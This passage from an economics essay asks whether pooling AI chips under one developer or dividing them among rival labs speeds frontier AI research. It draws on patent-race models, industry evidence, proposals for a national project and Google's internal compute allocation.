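The two models also leave out accumulated knowledge. A firm that has done research for five years has the same chance of success this month as one that started yesterday, if they spend the same amount. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can pull ahead under this assumption, so they keep competing until someone succeeds. When experience counts and discovery is nearly certain, a firm that has fallen far enough behind may give up, and the leader can then slow down. Gilbert also describes simulations by Doraszelski (2003) in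 which the leader relies on its past research and a follower spends more to catch up. AI labs build on their earlier experiments, so a rival's effect on the leader depends partly on how far behind the rival is.

### A race for a fixed supply of chips

In both models, a new firm brings new resources into the race. Loury's firms together spend $18 billion in the two-firm race and $24 billion in the three-firm race. If the supply of chips is fixed, a third lab can get chips only by taking them from the other two or from users outside the race. Once the labs have all the available chips, the extra $6 billion only raises the price.

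Suppose every lab devotes the same share x of its compute to research. Total research compute is then x × K, whether one lab holds the pool or three do. If a lab's success rate were proportional to its research compute, three labs with a third of the pool each would have a combined rate of

3 × (xK/3) = xK,

the same as a single developer with everything. Entry alone would not bring the first success any closer. Rivalry could still change the research share, and it could change how well labs use the compute they give to research.

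Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of this kind to study how racing affects the risk of catastrophe. The pace of progress is

φ × (xK)^ε,

where φ is the productivity of research, which rises as the models improve. The research elasticity ε is 0.5, so four times the research compute doubles the pace.

In Gan's illustrative scenario, the world's labs have built AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. With 50% of compute going to research and total compute doubling every six months, they need another 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Halving the research share to 25% increases this to 22.1 months. The delay is fairly small because returns to research compute diminish and because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

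The same formula gives a rough limit on how much incentives can change the date. If a secure monopolist cut its research share from 50% to 20%, in proportion to the $40 million and $100 million gains in the opening example, it would need 23.5 months. If fierce competition pushed the share to 95%, leaving 5% for safety and nothing for customers, the labs would need 14.6 months. This large difference in incentives changes the date by about nine months. These results depend on the assumed elasticity, and Gan chose the scenario's figures for illustration instead of estimating them from the labs' records.

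### Evidence from patents, processors and hard disks

In theory, competition can either increase or reduce innovation, so economists have looked for the effect in data. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, studied 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how low profit margins were. They used policy changes, such as privatisations and the European single market, to separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation on competition. Innovation rose with competition until near the middle of the range, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5% of sales, and then fell.

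Aghion and Bloom's team explain this curve by how far apart competitors are in technology. Suppose a firm that gets ahead of its rival earns 50, while the laggard earns nothing. When competition is soft, two firms with equal technology earn 30 each, so either gains 20 by pulling ahead. When competition is fierce, they earn only 5 each, so either gains 45 by pulling ahead. But a laggard that catches up gains 30 under soft competition and only 5 under fierce competition. More competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate and discourages laggards. In fiercely competitive industries, one of two level firms soon pulls ahead, so more of the potential innovators are laggards.

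The leading AI labs look closely matched. In November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, users preferred answers from OpenAI's best model to those from Anthropic's best model, which ranked fourth, about 58% of the time. This suggests the labs are on the rising side of the curve, where more competition leads to more innovation. But patents capture little of what secretive AI labs discover, and the British data compare degrees of competition but include no firm that controls a whole field's research. The curve also may not hold everywhere. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers.

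*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) addresses a question much closer to the comparison with a single developer. Intel and AMD made nearly all the processors for personal computers. Goettler and Gordon used data from 1993 to 2004 to estimate a model in which the two companies set prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade. When they simulated the market with Intel alone, processor quality improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices cost consumers about $12 billion a year.

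Intel would have had a reason to innovate even without AMD, because processors last for years. Once most customers had a recent one, Intel could sell more only by offering something better. Without AMD, it could also have charged more for each improvement. AI labs, like Intel and AMD, are few and improve their products quickly, but they sell access by subscription or by use. A single AI developer would keep collecting fees for last year's model, so it would have less need to persuade customers to upgrade. Goettler and Gordon show that a monopolist can innovate as fast as a firm with a competitor, but their main mechanism, the need to sell upgrades to existing customers, applies only weakly to AI.

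Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied hard-disk makers between 1996 and 2016, when mergers and exits reduced about a dozen companies to three. They estimated a model in which firms repeatedly choose whether to innovate, merge or leave. In this model, the incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of firms increased from one to about three, then levelled off. Their simulations roughly supported the rule of thumb that regulators should block mergers once only three firms remain.

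Hard-disk makers resemble AI labs more closely, both in the number of firms and in the succession of improved products. If the same pattern held in AI, going from three labs to one would reduce the incentive to innovate much more than going from five to three. But the disk makers were consolidating in a mature market, while the AI market is growing rapidly. Like the processor makers, they could also expand research by spending more, without drawing on a fixed supply of one essential input. The hard-disk study is therefore better evidence about how much labs want to do research than about how fast they would progress with a fixed supply of chips.

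### Whether frontier AI tends towards monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. If frontier AI is one, competition alone could leave a single developer. Korinek and Vipra find some tendency toward this outcome. Training a model is expensive, but using it costs much less, and the same model can write code or plan a holiday, so a lab with many customers can spread the training cost widely. Spending on compute for leading models has also roughly tripled every year, which reduces the number of labs that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it would grow faster than that spending.

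In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to the natural monopoly claim mainly because training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training a frontier model at $1 billion, the cost of serving OpenAI's users at about $5 billion, and the company's expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On these figures, one supplier would spend $6 billion, while two that each trained a model and divided the customers would together spend $7 billion. A single supplier is still cheaper, so the market meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly. But about $8 billion is left over after serving customers, enough to pay for eight such training runs if competition did not lower prices.

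This calculation leaves out most of the research. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At the same ratio, a $1 billion run would mean about $10 billion in R&D costs, more than even a single lab could pay from the $8 billion of revenue available. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 also show far more spending on R&D than on serving customers. Goldstein and Salib recognise that the labs are losing money and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. A lab can cut that spending, but it then risks falling behind the frontier.

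Staying slightly behind the leading labs is much cheaper than leading. DeepSeek spent just over $5 million training V3, not counting earlier research, and the model outperformed the original GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib expect such followers to keep arriving about six months after the leaders, because training methods improve quickly and each further gain in capability takes much more compute than the last. They conclude that no lab can charge monopoly prices for long. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input for its o3 model and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Cheap imitation keeps the market for slightly older models competitive, but it does not fund frontier research, and it gives leaders less time to recover their costs.

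The market has changed a good deal since Korinek and Vipra described it. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for about 69% of spending on generative AI, including 30% that went through Microsoft, and Google had 7%. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and competition had pushed prices close to the cost of running the models. In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib still counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps xAI at the frontier. In March, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year, but Anthropic was catching up.

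Compute is also spread across several companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the largest share of the five leading labs' compute, at 28%. By the sum of squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, the group was about as concentrated as 4.5 labs of equal size. OpenAI's revenue share and compute share measure different things, so comparing them does not show how much its position weakened. But neither share suggests that one lab is taking over.

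Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise to third place in the 2024 ranking, only 17 months after its founding, as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier. That example now looks less simple, because two years later xAI was renting much of its compute to its competitors. A newcomer with enough money can get near the top, but to stay there it has to keep paying for new generations of models.

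AI revenue may have grown about as fast as spending on training. If that spending kept tripling each year from 2023, it would have grown about twentyfold by March 2026, and the whole market would have had to grow from $3 billion to about $60 billion a year to keep up. OpenAI alone had revenue of more than $25 billion a year, Anthropic was closing in on it, and Google was also selling AI. Investors can cover a shortfall for a time, so it would not force labs out at once.

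Another force towards monopoly is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models can use them to develop the next generation faster, and its lead would keep growing as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. The narrowing revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is only weak evidence that OpenAI's early lead did not start such a loop, because the loop would depend on models that labs may use internally for months before releasing them.

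If only one lab could afford to stay at the frontier, it would still have to defend its monopoly against followers six months behind, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. It would be a secure monopolist, as in Arrow's model, only if it also controlled the chips those followers need.

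## What dividing the chips does to the rate of research

A monopolist may have less reason to do research than a lab with competitors. But if it also held every chip, it would have more compute for each hour its researchers worked. The size of that advantage depends on how much additional compute speeds up research.

### The research equation

The research equation in Gan's model puts a single developer's pace at φ(xK)^ε, with an assumed elasticity of 0.5. Now divide the same chips equally among n labs that learn nothing from each other and give the same share to research. Each lab has xK/n to work with, so its rate is

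φ(xK/n)^ε = n^(−ε) × φ(xK)^ε.

With three labs and an elasticity of 0.5, each lab works at 3^(−0.5), or 58%, of the single developer's rate. No lab gets ahead of the other two, so the frontier also advances at 58%. Each lab has lost two-thirds of the chips but only 42% of the speed, because of diminishing returns. The table gives each lab's rate for other cases:

| Research elasticity ε | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
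|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 76% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 44% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Real labs have unequal shares of compute, and the frontier depends on the fastest lab. At an elasticity of 0.5, OpenAI, with 28% of the five leading labs' compute, would do research at 53% of the rate possible with the whole pool, compared with 45% for each of five equal labs.

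A rival can make up for having fewer chips by using a larger share of them for research. If three rivals split the single developer's chips equally, each must devote three times the single developer's share to research to match it, whatever the elasticity. That is impossible if the single developer devotes more than a third of its compute to research. Anthropic's share is roughly 0.62, so none of the three rivals could match a single developer with the same share.

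Three rivals that split the chips equally could each keep up with a complacent monopolist. In the extreme case from the comparison of incentives, a secure monopolist devotes 20% of its chips to research, while labs in fierce competition devote 95%. Each rival then uses 32% of the whole pool for research and works 26% faster than the monopolist. If the rivals devote a more ordinary 50%, each uses 17% of the pool for research and works 9% slower than the monopolist.

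The evidence on ε is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an indirect way to estimate it. A firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes, so an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to it. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. That leaves at most two-thirds for compute, so 1% more compute would add at most about 0.67% to total research effort. If 1% more effort raised the pace of progress by 0.75%, ε would be at most about 0.5. But the 0.75 is only a guess, and a direct attempt to measure how easily labs can replace researchers with compute was inconclusive.

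Dividing the industry also divides its researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a version of the research equation with both inputs, in which the rate is proportional to

(E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments and L is the number of researchers. Economists call this form, with each input raised to a power and the results multiplied, a Cobb-Douglas function. If α is one-third and λ is 0.75, dividing only the chips among three labs reduces each lab's rate to 58%. Dividing the researchers as well reduces it to 44%.

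### A pool that keeps growing

These percentages describe one moment. To turn them into dates, the calculation has to allow for the growth of the chip supply.

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. The productivity of research depends only on how capable the models already are. Getting from one level of capability to another therefore takes a fixed total of research capacity, meaning (xK)^ε added up month by month. If a lab needs T₀ months to accumulate that total, a lab with m times as much compute needs T months, where

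e^(γT) = 1 + m^(−ε) × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity. With an elasticity of 0.5, γ is half the growth rate of compute, so capacity doubles every 12 months. Gan writes the formula for a lab that changes its research share, but tripling the lab's chips has the same effect on xK as tripling its share.

Suppose each of three rivals would finish in 18 months, the length of Gan's baseline scenario. Then e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. If the three merge, m is 3 and the right-hand side becomes 1 + 0.577 × 1.83, or 2.06, so the merged lab finishes in about 12.5 months. This estimate applies Gan's formula to a kind of merger the paper does not study.

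The merger saves 5.5 months, or 31%. It would have saved more if the chip supply had stayed constant, because the merged lab would then have needed 58% of the time, or 10.4 months. Other assumptions give similar results. The merged lab takes 14.5 months with an elasticity of 0.25, 11.2 months with an elasticity of 0.75, and 11.9 months if compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity recently has.

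A delay of a few months can leave a lab far behind in capability. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A lab that takes 18 months to finish covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. When the merged lab finishes, a lab that had stayed separate would be less than six months from finishing but only about a third of the way up the scale.

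For longer projects, the saving in Gan's formula approaches but never exceeds 9.5 months, which is how long the pool takes to triple if it doubles every six months. A lab with a third of the chips today will have as many in 9.5 months as the single developer has now, so it follows roughly the same path with that delay.

The main model of Whitfill and colleagues leads to the same conclusion in a different way. Algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experimental compute and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A lab with a third of the single developer's experimental compute, growing at the same rate, therefore ends up improving its methods just as fast, but from a lower level. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the lab is about 14 months behind the single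 developer. If compute stopped growing, that delay would lengthen for as long as research continued.

This model treats compute as the only scarce input to research, and the evidence for it is limited. It comes from comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the length of the tasks these models could complete rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. That supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the link between experiments and better methods, which mostly determines how much dividing research slows progress.

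### Where diminishing returns come from

The research equation can also favour dividing the chips if the next advance depends on one discovery that arrives at random, rather than on a series of steps that each lab must complete itself, as assumed so far. Suppose φ(xK)^ε is a lab's chance of making that discovery in a given month. Each of three labs then has 58% of the single developer's chance, and their chances add up to 173% of it. If the single developer would need 24 months on average, the first of the three labs would succeed after an average of about 14 months.

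In the earlier patent-race calculation, where the chance of success was proportional to compute, dividing the chips made no difference. With diminishing returns, three small efforts produce more than one large one. But this holds only if the labs' attempts are independent, and a single developer could try to get the same benefit by setting up three independent teams. So it matters why a lab with four times the compute gets only twice the results.

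One explanation is duplication. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of innovation underlies both the Whitfill and Cunningham papers, argued that people who do research at the same time sometimes find the same thing. Dividing them among separate firms would not prevent this. For example, there might be 40 ideas for improving a model, which every researcher would rank in the same order. A lab with enough compute for ten tests would try the best ten. With four times the compute it would try all 40, and the other 30 ideas together might be worth only as much as the first ten. If four labs divided that compute and kept their results secret, each would test the same ten. They would use the compute of 40 tests to get the results of ten, while a single developer could at least see the overlap and avoid it.

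Together, the labs would test more ideas if they ranked them differently from one another. A new method may look hopeless to one research director and promising to another, and a single developer with a strong view of what works might never test it. The random-discovery calculation is most convincing when labs disagree in this way.

Diminishing returns may also come from administration. A large research organisation needs more meetings and approvals, and its researchers may wait longer for decisions. Smaller labs would avoid some of this, so dividing the chips among them would recover part of the lost output.

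Extra chips also bring diminishing returns because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that developers need time for trial runs before they can scale up safely, and suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. If waiting accounts for most of the diminishing returns, extra chips do little to speed up a single developer, and dividing the chips among rivals does little to slow each of them down.

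Any of these causes could produce an elasticity of 0.5, so measuring how one lab's research responds to compute would not be enough to predict what happens when several labs share the chips.

### Experiments that need many chips

In the research equation, even a single chip produces some progress, but real experiments can have a minimum size. For example, a method for training across thousands of chips is hard to test on ten, no matter how long researchers run the test.

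Barnett distinguishes the total computation an innovation takes from the number of chips that must work at once. Nine of the 36 innovations in his catalogue used negligible computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them could still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading the memory needed in training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Developing the Transformer took only one machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips.

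The hardware used to develop an innovation grew about 2.1-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would use around 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that need substantial calculation, the median would take about 10^24 operations in total, which 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do in a month.

These requirements are small compared with a leading lab's compute. A lab with a third of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 would have had about two million H100-equivalents. If it used 62% of them for research, it could have run more than 1,200 such experiments at once. Dividing the pool among three labs would reduce how many new methods each could try, but would rarely make a typical method impossible to develop. However, Barnett counts only the first research on each method, and showing that a method still works in a very large model can take far more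 compute.

Experiments take up most of the labs' R&D compute, and many of them could run on a smaller lab's chips. The final training run is harder to divide, because if three labs each train a model on a third of the chips, none of them gets the model that all the chips could have produced.

The same methods also improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they studied made training about 20 times as efficient at 10^16 operations, a very small scale, and 3,360 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. A straight line between those two figures on logarithmic scales implies that tripling compute multiplies the efficiency gain by about 1.5. With three times the chips of each rival and the same methods, the single developer would then have about 4.5 times the effective compute. The factor of 1.5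 is very uncertain because it rests on the same long extrapolation as the study's other results for large models.

Such methods are also hard to recognise in small tests. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that labs with growing budgets put most of the extra compute into larger models and little into more training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that labs should increase model size and training data equally. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the first study. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two approaches are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team tested, and that one becomes more efficient only beyond it. A lab might even reject a method because it does worse in small models, although it would do better in large ones.

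This episode can support either side. Larger experiments exposed the error, which suggests that a developer with more chips has an advantage. But a different lab ran them two years later, and a single developer that had already settled on the first recipe might have had less reason to check it. Both teams also published their work, which labs now seldom do with their most valuable methods.

When the total supply of chips is growing, having only a third of it delays discoveries of this kind but doesn't rule them out. If an experiment needs a million H100-equivalents and each rival can spare only a third of a million, each can run it once its holdings have tripled, which takes a little over a year at recent growth rates.

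### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, a lab could use chips to test its researchers' ideas but not to do the researchers' work. Chips can now do some of that work by running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing code and launching experiments with little supervision. Agents run on the same chips that labs use to test ideas.

In early 2026, OpenAI's agents worked far fewer hours than its researchers. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which covers a longer period, reports that the figure rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher a day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday.

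By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, $2,400 a day would have rented about 36 H100s around the clock. The researcher's AI use probably took fewer chips than that, because list prices include OpenAI's margin. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

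The agents replace only part of what researchers do. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts their unaided success rate at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March, and at 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models. iXBT reports that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

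OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If they valued these sacrifices equally, compute contributes more than staff. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponent on compute would be about 1.4 times the exponent on staff, because 0.7 raised to the compute exponent must equal 0.6 raised to the staff exponent. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but this ratio is not far from the two-to-one split suggested by spending on salaries.

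The more work agents can do, the more a lab's pace depends on its chips. In the earlier example, compute had an exponent of 0.5 and researchers 0.25. If agents replaced researchers entirely, compute's exponent would rise to 0.75, and dividing the chips among three labs would cut each lab's rate to 44% instead of 58%. OpenAI expects a smaller effect of the same kind. It wrote in its September report that compute is a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits diminish.

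Writing more code does not speed up research proportionally, because other parts of the work can become the bottleneck. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the effect on Anthropic's researchers using a Cobb-Douglas function whose inputs are coding and everything else. The exponent on coding is the share of working time it took. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If coding had taken a third of their time and their other output stayed the same, their research output would have doubled, since the cube root of eight is two.

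METR later spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is some evidence against a model in which compute growth alone sets the pace. But it does not rule out a contribution from compute used for experiments or agents, and Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence from the public version.

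METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as new data arrived. Still, Anthropic had only about a fifth of the five leading labs' combined compute at the end of 2025. A lab can evidently double its pace with that much, even if it would go faster with more.

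Dividing the chips could eventually slow progress much more, because models help with research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would speed up by itself, without additional chips or staff, if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they see signs that it is increasing. Above the threshold, a developer that was a few months ahead could be far ahead in capability, because its progress would have sped up first.

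### Proposals for one national project

In November 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Such a programme might put the labs' chips under one organisation.

Berg and Ho estimated that a government AI project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. This assumes that the government would consolidate private companies' chips and invest as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year. The project could then complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. They thought the government could arrange the 7.4 gigawatts of electricity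 the run would need, which is more than New York City uses on average.

Only part of this comes from pooling. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five and bring scaling forward by about a year. The rest comes from extra money, which a government could also give to several competing labs.

A simple calculation also gives about a year. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they take 13 months to grow by a factor of 4.5. At the end of 2025, the five labs together had only 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Growing by that factor takes 11 months at fourfold annual growth, and nearly 16 months at the 2.6-fold annual growth of the world's computing capacity.

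The merged project would have the chips a year early, but it would start with the methods its member labs already had and would need time to find better ones. By Gan's formula, if a lab needs 18 months, a project with 4.5 times its compute would finish in 10.8 months, about seven months sooner.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, accepts that combining compute would speed up development but doubts that a centralised project would be faster overall. Such a project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might also respond by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. TSMC makes its chips there, so a blockade would slow the growth of the project's chip supply.

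Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate the size of these losses, but the research equation gives the loss at which merging would no longer speed up research. When three equal labs merge, their combined chips raise the pace by a factor of 1.73, so bureaucracy and lost variety would have to reduce research productivity by 42% to cancel this gain. With a 20% loss, the merged lab would still finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. If the project had 4.5 times the compute of the largest lab, the loss would have to reach 53%.

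Delay could cancel the gain more easily. Merging three labs saves 5.5 months in the growing-pool calculation, so a reorganisation that stopped research for that long would cancel the whole gain. The labs use different chips, and Anthropic's years of work on software for its own mix suggest that combining the labs' systems would be slow. However, a merger would not stop all research, because the labs could keep existing projects running while they combined the rest.

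Hadshar and Davidson argue that economies of scale are a reason to have fewer projects, but not necessarily only one, because competition might increase innovation enough to justify running several. With an elasticity of 0.5, going from five equal labs to three makes each lab 29% faster, and going from three to one adds another 73%. In the hard-disk industry, the incentive to innovate rose most between one firm and three. Going from three labs to one would therefore bring the largest gain from pooling chips and, if AI resembles hard disks, the largest loss of incentive to use them for research.

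## How one organisation divides its chips among its own teams

A single developer gains from pooling chips only if it gives them to the right projects. Managers can rank projects centrally. They can also give researchers their own budgets, sometimes as credits that buy chips at a changing internal price, or let several teams work on the same problem and then give most of the chips to the most successful team. Google has tried both credits and central priorities, and several of its former researchers have described working under them.

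### Credits at Google Brain

Until 2023, researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, mostly chose their own projects. Each received credits for buying chips at a price that rose and fell with demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used a teammate's while that person was asleep or on holiday.

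David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI before he became one of Brain's leaders, thinks this system kept Google from building GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024), he recalls that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, was already talking in 2017 about a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Luan believes Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

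Even a popular project can fail if every colleague must agree to it. If each of 19 colleagues has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is 0.9^19, or about 14%. Credits suit small experiments, because the people who know most about an experiment decide whether it is worth the credits. They suit large training runs poorly, because a run that gets half the chips it needs does not produce half the model.

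Credits can divide the chips into smaller shares than competition between labs would. With a research elasticity of 0.5, 20 researchers who split the pool equally and learned nothing from each other would each work at 22% of the rate possible with the whole pool. If three rival labs split the same pool equally, each would work at 58% of that rate. Brain's researchers did learn from each other, so their loss was smaller.

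Luan worked at both labs, and his account supports his own view that a research leader should gather people around a few good ideas and move resources to whatever is working. GPT-3 was also a large bet that succeeded. If bigger models had stopped improving, Brain's many small projects would have looked wiser.

### Central priorities after the merger

Gardizy and Efrati reported in *Google's Cloud Unit Gains Key AI Chip Team to Compete With Microsoft* that Google merged its two labs, Brain and London-based DeepMind, in 2023 to speed up its AI work. DeepMind had always been more top-down than Brain. The merged lab gave priority to Gemini, the model Google built to compete with OpenAI's.

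According to Andrew Dai, who worked at both Brain and the merged lab, individual researchers still share some chips, but fewer when Google is training a large model. He told the Los Angeles Times that one large run in 2024 halted some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more compute now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

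Dai left Google to build a model that understood images better. In the summer of 2025 he had photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, and it could not tell. He concluded that he would never get the chips for his idea at Google, and founded a startup called Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin had left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. They thought reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, was the next big advance, and Antonoglou felt that Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training. Anna Goldie left to co-found Ricursive Intelligence even though Google offered her more compute to stay.

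Shazeer's departure attracted the most attention. He had left Google in 2021 and returned in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with his startup, Character.AI, according to Quartz (2026). Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he joined OpenAI, Hindustan Times reports. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the cut influenced his decision.

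Google says it allocates compute through a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances current customers' needs with long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research comes first and that Google Cloud gives up revenue as a result, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. He did not say how much revenue. Cloud revenue still grew 82% in a year. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports complaints from researchers who could not get chips that the company was renting to outsiders.

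Pichai and the researchers could both be right, because DeepMind may have first claim on Google's chips while most of DeepMind's share goes to Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who ran the lab until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research, according to Hindustan Times. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also sometimes overrides the formal process by moving compute to projects he considers important.

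Google may have lost some good researchers and ideas by concentrating on Gemini, but this did not keep it from the frontier. For much of 2026 the strategy seemed to be failing. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by August Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. SemiAnalysis wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, and blamed departures and "poor compute allocation". But by the end of November four new Gemini models were competing at the top of industry benchmarks, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

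The recovery does not prove that the priorities were right. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credits much of the recent improvement to AI models that help build the next ones. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind has also given some of its AI agents a compute budget, which they spend on experiments for the next Gemini. The lab has not disclosed the size of that budget.

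### How many approaches to try

Whoever divides the chips, whether managers or researchers, must choose how many approaches to try at once. The economist Richard Nelson studied this question for the United States Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he found the case for parallel projects strongest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. He developed this work further in a well-known 1961 article.

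Suppose a lab has several ideas for a new training method. Each has an independent 30% chance of working, and each takes six months to test. If the lab tests n ideas at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^n.

| Ideas tested at once | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |
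| 5 | 83% | 7 points |

Testing four ideas one after another gives the same 76% chance of at least one success, but can take two years. However, the lab can stop at the first success, so it runs about 2.5 tests on average instead of four. Testing in parallel therefore saves time but uses more chips.

If a success is worth ten times the cost of a test, the fourth idea is barely worth testing and the fifth is not. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of trials falls as each trial becomes more expensive. A developer should therefore test many methods in small experiments but attempt very few of the largest training runs. This approach will still miss methods whose advantage appears only at large scale.

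Separate firms may run too many tests. In the same example, suppose each firm tests one idea and the successful firms have equal chances of winning the whole prize. Firms would keep entering until there were nine, because the ninth could still expect to win slightly more than its test cost. The last five tests would together add only 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so a single developer could stop at four. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which uncertainty justifies some duplication but competing firms may do too much. With a fixed supply of chips, though, nine AI labs could not all run their tests at full scale.

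### Contests between teams

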